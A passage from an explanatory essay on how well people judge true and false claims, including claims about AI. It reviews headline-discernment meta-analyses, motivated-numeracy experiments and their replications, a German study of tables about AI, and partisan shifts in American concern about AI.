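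This calculation only illustrates the method, because pooling rates mixes people with different thresholds and makes them look less discerning than they are. Suppose one person accepts 84 per cent of true headlines and 50 per cent of false ones, while another accepts 50 per cent and 16 per cent. Each has a d′ of 0.99, but their combined rates of 67 and 33 per cent give only 0.88. Sultan and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, headlines and experiments, which gave a d′ of 1.19. They also found no overall response bias with the model, though single experiments showed a clear bias in one direction or the other.

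### Results from 40 countries

Pfänder and Altay combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, although most participants lived in Europe or the United States and only 2 per cent in Africa. They worked from average ratings and could not calculate d′ for every study, so they used Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average ratings of true and false news divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

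The result was 1.12, which is large by psychology's usual standards. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random rating of a true item would be higher than a random rating of a false one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if people could not tell them apart. True news had the higher average rating in 298 of 303 comparisons and in every country. In the 22 articles with data on individuals, 80 per cent of participants rated true news as more accurate on average, and 12 per cent rated false news as more accurate.

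Not everyone expected this. In a survey of 150 misinformation researchers that Pfänder and Altay cite, only 53 per cent agreed that people could tell truth from falsehood. People generally do no better than chance when they try to tell whether someone is lying to them, but false news may offer better clues than a liar does. It tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news, and the outlets that people trust least publish more of it.

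Participants were also better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. Pfänder and Altay call this a scepticism bias. The effect (0.32) was much smaller than the effect for discernment and less consistent, appearing in 203 of the 303 comparisons and 59 per cent of individuals.

Part of this bias probably comes from cautious ratings rather than disbelief. Someone who rates a true story "somewhat accurate" instead of "very accurate" has accepted the story but still made a small error by this measure. In studies with only two answers, such as yes and no, the bias was less than half as large as in studies with four-point scales. This may help explain why Sultan and colleagues, who reduced every scale to "true" or "false", found no overall bias.

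### Who judges headlines well

Sultan and colleagues also estimated how d′ varied with people's characteristics, holding the other characteristics in the model constant. For age, education and analytical thinking, the table compares people two standard deviations apart, which for age is about 31 years.

| Comparison | Difference in d′ | Response bias |
|---|---|---|
| Higher or lower score for analytical thinking | +0.66 | More inclined to say "false" |
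| Older or younger | +0.38 | More inclined to say "false" |
| More or less education | +0.07 | More inclined to say "true" |
| Republican or Democrat | −0.42 | More inclined to say "true" |

The cognitive reflection test measured analytical thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if five machines make five parts in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 parts? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. For a person with no response bias, the difference of 0.66 roughly corresponds to judging 78 per cent of headlines correctly instead of 67 per cent. This result is a correlation, so it does not show that practising such puzzles would help anyone judge the news.

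Education made little or no difference. *Educated but easily fooled?*, a public summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes more educated people as "just as likely to fall for misinformation" as others. That slightly overstates the evidence, since the plausible range for the difference ran from 0.00 to 0.13, so education may have a small benefit. The analysis also compared people with the same analytical thinking scores, so it would miss any benefit education provides by improving analytical thinking. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that more schooling alone would protect people from false news.

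Older people did better than younger ones, although older people who join online experiments may be more used to the internet than others their age. Other research has found that older people share more misinformation, so being able to recognise a false story does not always stop people from passing it on.

Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones, but the analysis left out independents and could not identify the cause. Sultan and colleagues suggest that supporters of the two parties get different information, and cite research finding that misinformation in the United States more often favoured conservative positions. Members of both parties were also more likely to believe headlines that suited their own side.

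Familiarity had a much larger effect on response bias than any characteristic in the table. In the six experiments that asked about it, people were far more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, whether it was true or false. They were not clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines seemed familiar. People who repeatedly hear a claim about AI may therefore come to believe it without any new evidence.

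All these figures depend on how researchers recruit participants. Participants recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had a d′ 0.60 higher than those recruited through Lucid, another supplier of survey participants. That difference is almost as large as the one for analytical thinking, so the average of 1.19 is not a precise measure of the American public's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

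### When most news is true

Almost all the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled used equal numbers of true and false headlines. People meet far fewer falsehoods in daily life. In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) estimate that misinformation makes up about 5 per cent of the online news that people in the United States and Europe consume. Most of the research behind this figure counts all news from outlets known for false, deceptive, low-quality or highly partisan stories as misinformation. It leaves out group chats, memes and people's own posts, and the share may be higher in poorer countries.

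The proportion of false items, or base rate, makes a large difference to the kinds of mistakes people make. Suppose that someone with the average accuracy in the American experiments reads 1,000 news items, of which 50 are false:

| | Believed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True items | 651 | 299 | 950 |
| False items | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Total | 667 | 333 | 1,000 |

Of the 333 items this person rejects, 299 are true, or about nine in ten. If half of the 1,000 items had been false, only about a third of the rejected ones would have been true. This person is equally accurate in both cases, but when true items are 19 times as common as false ones, there are many more chances to reject a true item by mistake.

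The calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that people are as suspicious at home as in an experiment. Webster and colleagues describe a study in which Orchinik and colleagues showed one group a set of headlines that was 80 per cent true and another group a set that was 80 per cent false. Each group was worse at recognising the rarer kind, so people seem to adjust to what they usually see, and readers of mostly true news may become more trusting.

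But even for a very trusting reader, four in five rejected items would be true. Someone with the same d′ of 0.93 who believed 95 per cent of true news would also believe about 76 per cent of false news. Out of the same 1,000 items, this person would reject about 48 true ones and 12 false ones.

### The cost of teaching suspicion

Campaigns against misinformation often encourage people to be more suspicious of what they read, which can do harm if people don't also become more discerning. Suppose a campaign raises c by 0.3 for the average participant in the American experiments and leaves d′ unchanged. Belief in false headlines falls from 33 to 23 per cent, so the campaign would look like a success in a trial that used only false headlines. But belief in true headlines also falls, from 69 to 57 per cent. Among 1,000 news items with 50 false ones, the participant now believes 5 fewer false items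 and 107 fewer true ones.

People who seem to have become better at spotting misinformation may instead have become more likely to call all news false. Sultan and colleagues cite a reanalysis that found this had happened.

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier compared the possible gains from fighting misinformation and from increasing trust in reliable news. They scored the quality of people's information as the percentage of all news items that are reliable and believed, minus the percentage that are misinformation and believed. They assumed that people believe 60 per cent of reliable news and 30 per cent of misinformation. If 5 per cent of news is misinformation, the score is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30, or 55.5. If people stopped believing any misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5 points. If they believed 62 per cent of reliable news instead of 60, it would rise by 1.9.

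This score's weakness is that it counts every item equally. If a parent believes a false story and refuses treatment for a sick child, the harm may outweigh the good of believing a hundred ordinary true stories. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true report could counter each false one, so believing the true report would do as much good as believing the false one would do harm. This argument holds only if somebody publishes the true report and it reaches the same people.

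The same trade-off applies to advice about AI. Readers who learn to dismiss all warnings as hype will reject accurate reports of dangerous behaviour along with exaggerated ones. Dismissing everything AI companies publish about safety will keep readers from believing empty promises, but they will also miss real improvements.

How much general suspicion would harm people depends on how many of the claims they meet are false, and the 5 per cent figure is for news in general, not for claims about AI. If people judge as accurately as they did in the American experiments, most of the items they reject will be false only when more than about a third of all items are false. The share of false claims may well be that high for some anonymous accounts and product advertisements, but it is probably lower for a careful newspaper. Teaching people which sources deserve suspicion therefore makes more sense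 than making them suspicious of everything.

### How far the results reach

Most researchers take their false headlines from fact-checking websites and their true ones from mainstream news outlets. Fact-checkers need claims that they can clearly disprove, so these false headlines may be easier to recognise than most false news. In three of the papers that Pfänder and Altay reviewed, researchers avoided this problem by collecting headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Participants judged the headlines soon afterwards, as did fact-checkers or, in one case, the researchers themselves. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse than average at telling true news from false, and they erred more towards believing false news than doubting true news. The general finding that people lean towards scepticism may therefore depend on how researchers choose their headlines.

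People also do worse when even the true claims are in dispute. In *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 19,037 people in 19 countries during the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The survey asked about ten claims that fact-checkers had investigated, some of which proved true. The chance that a participant would rate a random true claim above a random false one was only about 62 per cent, or a d′ of roughly 0.4. Participants also leaned towards judging claims false, with an average c of about +0.41. Disputed claims about AI may resemble these claims more than they resemble ordinary headlines, because they also concern fast-changing events that few people can check for themselves.

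Participants also know they are supposed to judge accuracy, which may make them more careful than people scrolling through their phones for entertainment. Haste probably makes people less discerning too. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that people who had to answer quickly were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more inclined to answer "true" or "false" overall.

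Outside experiments, people can look at where a story comes from, and many avoid unreliable outlets altogether. It is unclear whether seeing the source helps. Sultan and colleagues found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines came with a source (d′ was about 0.44 higher), while Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference in their larger collection of studies.

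The experiments also don't measure the faulty inferences that people draw from accurate statements. In an article on the website of the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, the computational social scientist Jevin West points out that plenty of things "are true, but they are completely misleading". For example, one reader might read an accurate headline about a chatbot passing a medical licensing exam and conclude that it can safely replace a doctor. Another might read an accurate headline about a chatbot failing a children's puzzle and conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous. A discernment test would mark both readers correct for believing the headlines.

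Psychologists also seem to have done little, if any, testing of how well people judge claims about AI. In the review by Webster and colleagues, 31 per cent of studies used political stories, 22 per cent used stories about COVID-19 and under 2 per cent used stories about science. The review has no category for AI, although some studies with mixed topics may have included a few stories about it.

Some researchers have tested people on falsehoods produced by AI rather than on claims about AI. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, people who received no training had a median d′ of only 0.25 (0 means no ability to tell the two apart) when they judged real headlines and AI-generated visual misinformation. This suggests that AI can produce convincing fakes, but it isn't evidence that people are bad at judging claims about what AI can do.

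The results for other news may not carry over to AI. A sensational tone helps people recognise false stories, but an accurate report of a new AI system can sound as sensational as an invented one. Many people also do poorly in quizzes on how chatbots work, which suggests they have little background knowledge to check such a report against.

A direct test would need true and false claims that make AI look dangerous, and equal numbers of true and false claims that make it look harmless. Researchers would have to score the two kinds separately, because if the scores were combined, someone who believed every alarming claim and rejected every reassuring one would have a d′ of 0 and a c of 0, and so would someone who did the opposite.

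## Motivated reasoning and how it is tested

People who disagree about AI often accuse one another of believing what they want to believe. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when the conclusion people want to reach shapes how they process evidence. A programmer who hopes that AI will never replace her might look for flaws in a study that found it could write good code, but accept a weaker study that found it could not. An investor in an AI company might do the reverse. In the headline experiments, Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to believe headlines that suited their own side. That alone doesn't show that they reasoned badly, because they may have started with different information.

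Some motivated thinking is harmless or even useful. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) see nothing wrong with people looking for information on subjects they care about, and point out that someone with no wish to find the truth would hardly investigate anything. They object when people who could otherwise have understood the evidence disregard or misread it to protect their identity.

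### Reading one study differently without bias

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It combines a person's prior belief, which is what the person thought likely before seeing the evidence, with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

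Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that self-driving taxis crash less often than human drivers, while a cyclist puts the chance at 20 per cent. Both read a study that found the taxis crash less often. They agree that such a study would get this result 80 per cent of the time if the taxis were safer and 20 per cent of the time if they were not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The engineer's odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94 per cent. The cyclist's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50 per cent. Both have changed their minds by as much as the evidence justifies, and they still disagree. Either may have formed the prior belief through wishful thinking, but neither has misread this study.

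They may also have good reason to trust the source to different degrees. If the taxi company ran the study, the cyclist might expect it to report a favourable result 80 per cent of the time if the taxis were safer and 60 per cent of the time if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.33, and the cyclist's probability that the taxis are safer rises from 20 to 25 per cent. On the same assumptions, the company would report an unfavourable result 20 per cent of the time if the taxis were safer and 40 per cent of the time if they were not, a ratio of 2 in the other direction. So people who give more weight to a company's bad news about its product than to its good news need not be biased.

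People's opinion of how good a study is can reasonably depend on what it found. Suppose the engineer and the cyclist each think a study is equally likely to be careful, and right 80 per cent of the time, or careless, and right half the time. If the study finds that the taxis are safer, the engineer should put the chance that it was careful at 58 per cent and the cyclist at 39 per cent. Congenial evidence, which supports what a person already believes or wants to believe, therefore tends to look better even to someone who reasons perfectly. Researchers cannot tell bias from consistent reasoning just by asking people to rate studies they like and dislike.

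The cyclist's reasoning would be motivated if he gave the study less weight because he disliked its conclusion, not because he had grounds to doubt it. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) describes a model by Andrew Little in which people follow Bayes' theorem but give unwelcome evidence less weight, and sometimes reject it completely. An observer would find it hard to tell them from people who distrust the source for good reason.

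Connor and colleagues note that two people can weigh the risks and benefits of a new technology differently without either making a mistake. Psychologists have tried to get around this problem by asking people what the numbers in a table show, a question that has a right answer.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, led the best-known experiment of this kind. In the spring of 2013, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. Some saw a trial of a skin cream:

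| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't. Because the groups differ in size, the answer depends on proportions. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 got better, or 74.8 per cent. Of the 128 who did not use it, 107 got better, or 83.6 per cent, so the cream seems to have done harm.

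Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts would give the wrong answer. A reader who looks only at the top row, where 223 is more than 75, or only at the left-hand column, where 223 is more than 107, concludes that the cream works. Another group saw the table with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer.

The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. The shortcuts lead to the conclusion that the ban increased crime, which opponents of gun control would prefer. But crime rose in about 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and 84 per cent of the others, so the table supports the ban. With the headings swapped, the shortcuts lead to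 the conclusion that supporters of gun control would prefer, and the right answer goes against their view.

Kahan and colleagues used the experiment to compare two explanations of political disputes about science. One is that people understand evidence poorly, in which case those who are good with numbers should disagree less about what the table shows. The other is that people are loyal to a group, in which case those who are good with numbers might use their skill to defend the group's position and disagree more. The researchers measured this skill, called numeracy, with nine word problems.

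Overall, 59 per cent of participants gave the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. Among the most numerate tenth, 75 per cent got the skin-cream table right, but only 57 per cent got the gun table right. Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin-cream table.

Partisans were much more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Among people who had answered three of the nine numeracy problems correctly, partisans who would welcome the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than partisans who would not. The gap was 45 points among people who had answered seven correctly. Numeracy helped a great deal when the right answer was welcome. A highly numerate conservative Republican was 21 points more likely than a less numerate one to see that crime had risen, and a highly numerate liberal Democrat was 32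 points more likely than a less numerate one to see that it had fallen. When the right answer was unwelcome, numeracy made no measurable difference.

Kahan and colleagues think people first take a mental shortcut and stop if they like the answer. If they dislike it, they look again, but only those who are good with numbers find the right answer. On this account, people behave sensibly from their own point of view. One person's opinion of gun control has practically no effect on crime, but that person can lose friends over it. The harm comes when millions of voters do the same and the public can't agree on the facts.

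Their results were less certain than this explanation may suggest. The extra 20 points of disagreement among the highly numerate had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 4 or as high as 36. Participants with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to interpret the table correctly when it showed that crime had risen than when it showed that crime had fallen. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political views expected a ban to fail. Prior beliefs as well as loyalty therefore seem to have affected how people read the numbers.

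### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have since tested both political bias in reading tables and the more surprising claim that numeracy makes the bias worse. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found signs of motivated reasoning in general but "failed to replicate" the effect of numeracy.

Kahan objected that their experiment could not have detected the effect because it used a different design and far fewer people, who varied too little in politics and numeracy. Sloman conceded that the sample was small and contained few conservatives, but stood by the report, partly because each participant had read several tables instead of one. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog published the correspondence in *Failure of failure to replicate*.

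Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's blog, explains why the extra tables did not solve the problem of low statistical power, meaning that the experiment had little chance of detecting the effect even if it was real. The experiment had 66 participants, all students, and 1 per cent were conservative. Showing each student more tables makes it easier to compare one table with another, but politics and numeracy differ between people, so measuring their effects takes more people. Brandt's argument is sound, and it means that this experiment is little evidence either way.

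Larger replication attempts followed, with mixed results. Connor and colleagues mention that Kahan and Ellen Peters replicated the original experiment with 1,596 people, and that an independent team found the effect in 504 Australians who read a table about climate change. Replications by the original researchers are less persuasive than independent ones, however.

Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, most of them British, with a table about whether stricter entry rules reduced radicalisation among immigrants. They found political bias, since egalitarian participants did worse when the table showed that the strict rules had worked. They did not find more bias among highly numerate participants, but this was not a strong test. They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money. Their numeracy quiz was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it was harder to distinguish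 good participants from very good ones. And every participant spent ten minutes researching online before reading the table, which might have changed how they reasoned.

*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) reports a test with high statistical power. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a method after seeing the data. They found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias.

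Participants might also know what a table shows but give the answer that supports their side. If so, paying them for correct answers should reduce the apparent bias. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2023), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, offered people money for correctly interpreting data about mask mandates. Later researchers count this experiment among those that did not reproduce the numeracy effect. Khanna and Sood (2018), who used tables about gun laws, concluded that people distort what they learn less often than earlier work had suggested. They warned, however, that reducing bias in one place can increase it in another. For example, a person who reports an unwelcome result correctly may still decide that the study is not credible.

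The most thorough test is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Kahan had argued that earlier failures might be due to small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 Americans from NORC's randomly recruited panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel would meet this objection. They put Kahan's numbers in tables on five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and higher taxes.

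Participants were 9.3 points more likely to get the table right when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them almost exactly as much whether it did or not. In the gun-control group, the pattern was the opposite of Kahan's. The less numerate half did 19 points better when the answer suited them, and the more numerate half only 2 points better, although this difference could be due to chance. If participants were divided evenly among the five topics, only about 470 saw the gun table, fewer than in the original experiment. The result for all five topics combined is much more secure.

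The evidence therefore still shows political bias in how people read tables, but it now only weakly supports the claim that greater numeracy makes the bias worse. The bias also looks smaller than it did before. About nine more people in 100 read a table correctly when the right answer suits their politics than when it does not. Most people would give the same answer either way.

*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy paper, questions whether Kahan correctly interprets the mechanism he describes, and says the science on these effects is "hardly settled".

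### Whether education or numeracy increases polarisation

Kahan's result became popular partly because it seemed to explain a pattern in opinion surveys. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) analysed surveys of American adults and found that liberals and conservatives with more education and scientific knowledge were further apart on climate change, stem-cell research and human evolution than those with less. They found little political division over genetically modified food or nanotechnology. In *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, Hutmacher and colleagues (2021) cite this study alongside Kahan's work as evidence that greater ability can lead to more motivated reasoning when a subject touches people's identity.

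The gap between liberals and conservatives can widen with education even when both groups become more accurate. Suppose that among people with little education, 60 per cent of liberals and 50 per cent of conservatives accept a well-supported finding, and that among the highly educated the figures are 85 and 55 per cent. The gap grows from 10 points to 30, but acceptance is higher in both groups. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023) reports that basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of people's beliefs about science across many subjects, and recommends teaching more of it. That finding is compatible with Drummond and Fischhoff's results.

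Surveys also can't show why educated partisans are further apart. These partisans may reason with more bias, or they may follow the news more closely and know better what their party thinks. To find out whether ability increases bias, researchers have to control the evidence people see, as Kahan and his critics did.

Most experiments on numeracy and motivated reasoning outside the United States have not found that numeracy increases bias. In one experiment, described by Linköping University (2019), Thérese Lind and colleagues asked 1,015 Swedes to interpret invented figures about refugees and crime, and the more numerate participants were less biased. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart, but that the evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy affected their bias towards their own attitude.

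### What Germans saw in tables about AI

Hemesath and Tepe adapted Kahan's method to AI. They used an online panel to recruit 1,692 German adults for one experiment and 2,464 for another, with quotas for age, sex, region and education. Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to AI and its regulation. They then read tables comparing AI with a human or a conventional alternative at processing applications for parking permits, driving cars safely and predicting whether prisoners would reoffend.

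One version of the parking table gave the number of applicants who were satisfied and dissatisfied with the service. The percentages are added here, since participants had to work them out for themselves:

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI, without human involvement | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The clerks have more satisfied applicants in total, but AI has the higher share. Another version swapped the two rows, so the clerks had the higher share. Hemesath and Tepe assigned the versions at random, so people who liked AI and people who disliked it could both get unwelcome results.

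As a control, other participants saw the same numbers with neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". If people with a certain attitude to AI were better at arithmetic, they would also do better with neutral labels. For parking permits and self-driving cars, attitudes to AI made no difference to how well participants did when the labels were neutral.

People's attitudes made a large difference when the labels mentioned AI. In the parking experiment, people whose attitudes very closely matched the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw neutral labels, while those whose attitudes strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. The pattern for self-driving cars was similar. In the table about prisoners, conflicting attitudes made people do worse, but matching ones did not clearly make them do better.

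These estimates are for people at the two ends of the scale, so the effect would be smaller for someone with mixed feelings about AI. The main figures also combine tables whose results favored AI with tables whose results went against it, so they do not show whether AI's admirers or its critics were more biased.

Views on regulation, measured by how far participants agreed that the government should regulate AI more strictly, mattered much less. They had no clear effect on how participants read the parking table and only a slight, uncertain effect on how they read the table about cars. The effect was clearer for the table about prisoners, where people whose views conflicted with the right answer were up to 15 points less likely to find it. The correlation between wanting stricter rules and disliking AI was only 0.31. Support for regulation is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will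 misread evidence about AI.

Poor measurement may also partly explain the weak result. Hemesath and Tepe had written several statements about regulation, but people's answers to them were too loosely related to combine, so they used a single statement instead. The effects were stronger when they tried another statement, which said that each person should judge the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves.

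More educated participants interpreted more tables correctly. Hemesath and Tepe found no substantial difference by education or political ideology in how biased participants were when reading evidence about AI, although their samples were too small to rule out moderate differences.

### Could prior beliefs explain the German result?

People's expectations about AI, as well as a preference for or against it, could explain these mistakes. The questionnaire that Hemesath and Tepe used covers both emotions, such as excitement or finding AI sinister, and opinions about how well AI performs and whether it makes errors. A person can think that AI makes many errors without wishing it to. Neutral labels don't separate the two explanations, because hiding which row is AI removes the influence of both hopes and expectations.

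Guessing could produce an effect of the size they found. Suppose 30 per cent of people always read the table correctly and the other 70 per cent guess. With neutral labels, half of the guesses are right, so 65 per cent of all answers are right. Now suppose everyone expects AI to do well, and those who guess choose AI 80 per cent of the time. Then 86 per cent of answers are right when AI is the correct choice and 44 per cent when it is not, which is 21 points above and below the neutral result, although nobody has distorted any evidence. The real participants found the tables hard enough for guessing to matter, since the share of correct answers was 52 per cent for parking permits, 66 per cent for cars and 61 per cent for prisoners.

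The wording of the questions may also have invited people to use their prior beliefs. The question for the table about cars was which type "do you think is more reliable?" Someone who had read a lot about self-driving car accidents could understand the table perfectly, consider it a single small test and still answer that ordinary cars are more reliable. The parking table is even weaker evidence. If clerks and AI were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 78 and 83 per cent about one time in nine. But its answer options concerned only which service applicants had rated better. That left less room for outside knowledge, yet attitudes had just as large an effect, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

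The table about prisoners had a different problem. It covered only prisoners who the experts or the AI system had predicted would not reoffend, and showed how many did. A system could do well on this measure by recommending release for very few people, which would keep many harmless prisoners in jail. Someone who noticed this would have good reason not to call the system "more reliable", whatever the percentages were.

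Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prior beliefs from that of political identity. They asked participants for their position before showing them the table, and people were about 6 points more likely to interpret the table correctly when it agreed with their prior belief. After allowing for this, the effect of political identity fell only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points. One survey question measures a person's beliefs imperfectly, so some of the remaining effect may come from prior beliefs. Even so, this is the best evidence that something other than prior beliefs affects how Americans read political data.

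No one has yet published a comparable test for AI. Researchers could ask people beforehand how well they expect AI to perform the particular task, then pay some of them for correct answers. Hemesath and Tepe suggest varying who supposedly collected the data, for example an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. If people discounted results from the think tank but not from the scientific body, that would be evidence that they distrust the source.

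Researchers could also make the arithmetic easier, which would leave less room for guessing. In the conference poster *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) report that people's first conclusions about a politically charged table leaned towards their ideology, but that the bias dropped significantly when they saw a simpler version of the problem. Hemesath and Tepe conclude that publishing test results will not be enough to win over people with firm views on AI. However, their participants had to calculate the percentages themselves, whereas a city that publishes an evaluation of its parking system can include them.

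## Party cues and partisan differences over AI

Party loyalty can affect how people read a table of figures, but most voters never see the figures. They are more likely to hear which politicians support or oppose an AI bill. A party cue is this kind of information about where a party or its leaders stand on a question. In the United States, Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did, but now Democrats worry more. Party cues are one possible reason for the change.

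### Why people follow their party, and when it misleads them

Following a party saves time and can lead to good decisions. Suppose a voter who skims a 200-page bill on AI audits would pick the side that serves her aims 60 per cent of the time. If her party, whose staff have read the bill, would pick that side 80 per cent of the time, she would do better to follow the party.

People need some political knowledge to use a party cue. Knowing that a politician is a Republican, for example, helps them judge how the politician voted only if they also know which party supported the bill. Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue (2023), in *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues*, gave people profiles of randomly chosen members of the House of Representatives and asked them to judge how each had voted. The profiles contained useful party cues and a varying number of irrelevant details. Even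 the most attentive members of the public did badly. State legislators were much more accurate, although the irrelevant details seem to have misled them too.

A cue can also mislead people who understand it, because a party may take a position for reasons that have little to do with its voters' aims. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party less when they learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced its position. This is sensible, because such an endorsement is weaker evidence that the policy is good. When voters don't know about the lobbying, a mistaken cue can do more damage than ignorance, because it shifts the opinions of millions of people in the same direction.

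### How much cues change opinions

Researchers usually measure the influence of a cue by asking two randomly assigned groups about the same policy and telling only one of them where the parties stand. Many experiments have found that people move towards their party leaders' position. But the policy descriptions in these experiments often give little detail, and the cue is hard to miss.

Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, used real journalism instead. He took 70 articles about political proposals from a large pool of news and prepared two versions of each, one with its party cues and one without. In experiments with representative samples of Americans, 12,177 people in all, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinions of the proposals.

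The experiments may understate the effect of party cues over time. Some readers would already have known their party's position, so removing it from the article would have made little difference to them. Hearing a cue repeatedly may also have a larger effect than reading it once.

The influence of party cues varies greatly between settings. A long-standing theory holds that people use cues as shortcuts, so cues should matter most to people who know little about a policy or don't think hard about it. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested both parts of the theory in two large experiments. They gave some of their American participants facts about the policy and put others in conditions that required more mental effort. The facts weakened the influence of party cues, while the extra effort had no measurable effect. For AI,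 this suggests that telling voters what a bill would do will reduce their reliance on party cues more than urging them to think critically about it.

People who rely less on cues are not necessarily judging the policy on its merits. In *Policy over party*, the NOMIS Foundation's summary of the experiments it helped fund, the researchers acknowledge that some people may search the policy details for new signs of what their social group would support. For example, a voter who reads that an AI bill requires audits for racial bias may guess that Democrats wrote it. The effect of information also varied by issue. Bergan and colleagues point out that extra details can make judgements worse if they distract people from a reliable cue.

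### How Democrats and Republicans changed places

Pew has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows the percentage who said it did, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. Most of the figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and the latest from Roser. The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate because it is based on the gap of about 15 points reported in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*.

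| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 45% | 31% | Republicans about 15 points higher |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans 13 points higher |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats 1 point higher |
| June 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats 7 points higher |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by about 15 points in both parties. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, and Pew also slightly changed its question, which in 2021 had asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Since 2023, concern has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans. The 7-point difference between the parties in 2026 is probably real, because the margin of error for comparing them in a survey of that size is about 4 points.

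Partisan differences are larger on other questions. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, according to Labow. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported in the same month that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Republicans may be nearly as likely as Democrats to feel uneasy about AI but less likely to consider it an urgent danger.

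Confidence in those responsible for AI has changed too. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the percentages who had little or no confidence in the government and in companies:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
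| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Over two years, Democrats went from being 16 points less likely than Republicans to doubt the government to being 13 points more likely. By March 2025, according to Anderson and Bishop, 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36 per cent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33 per cent trusted the European Union and 54 per cent trusted the United States.

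### A new president, leaders' cues, or different interests

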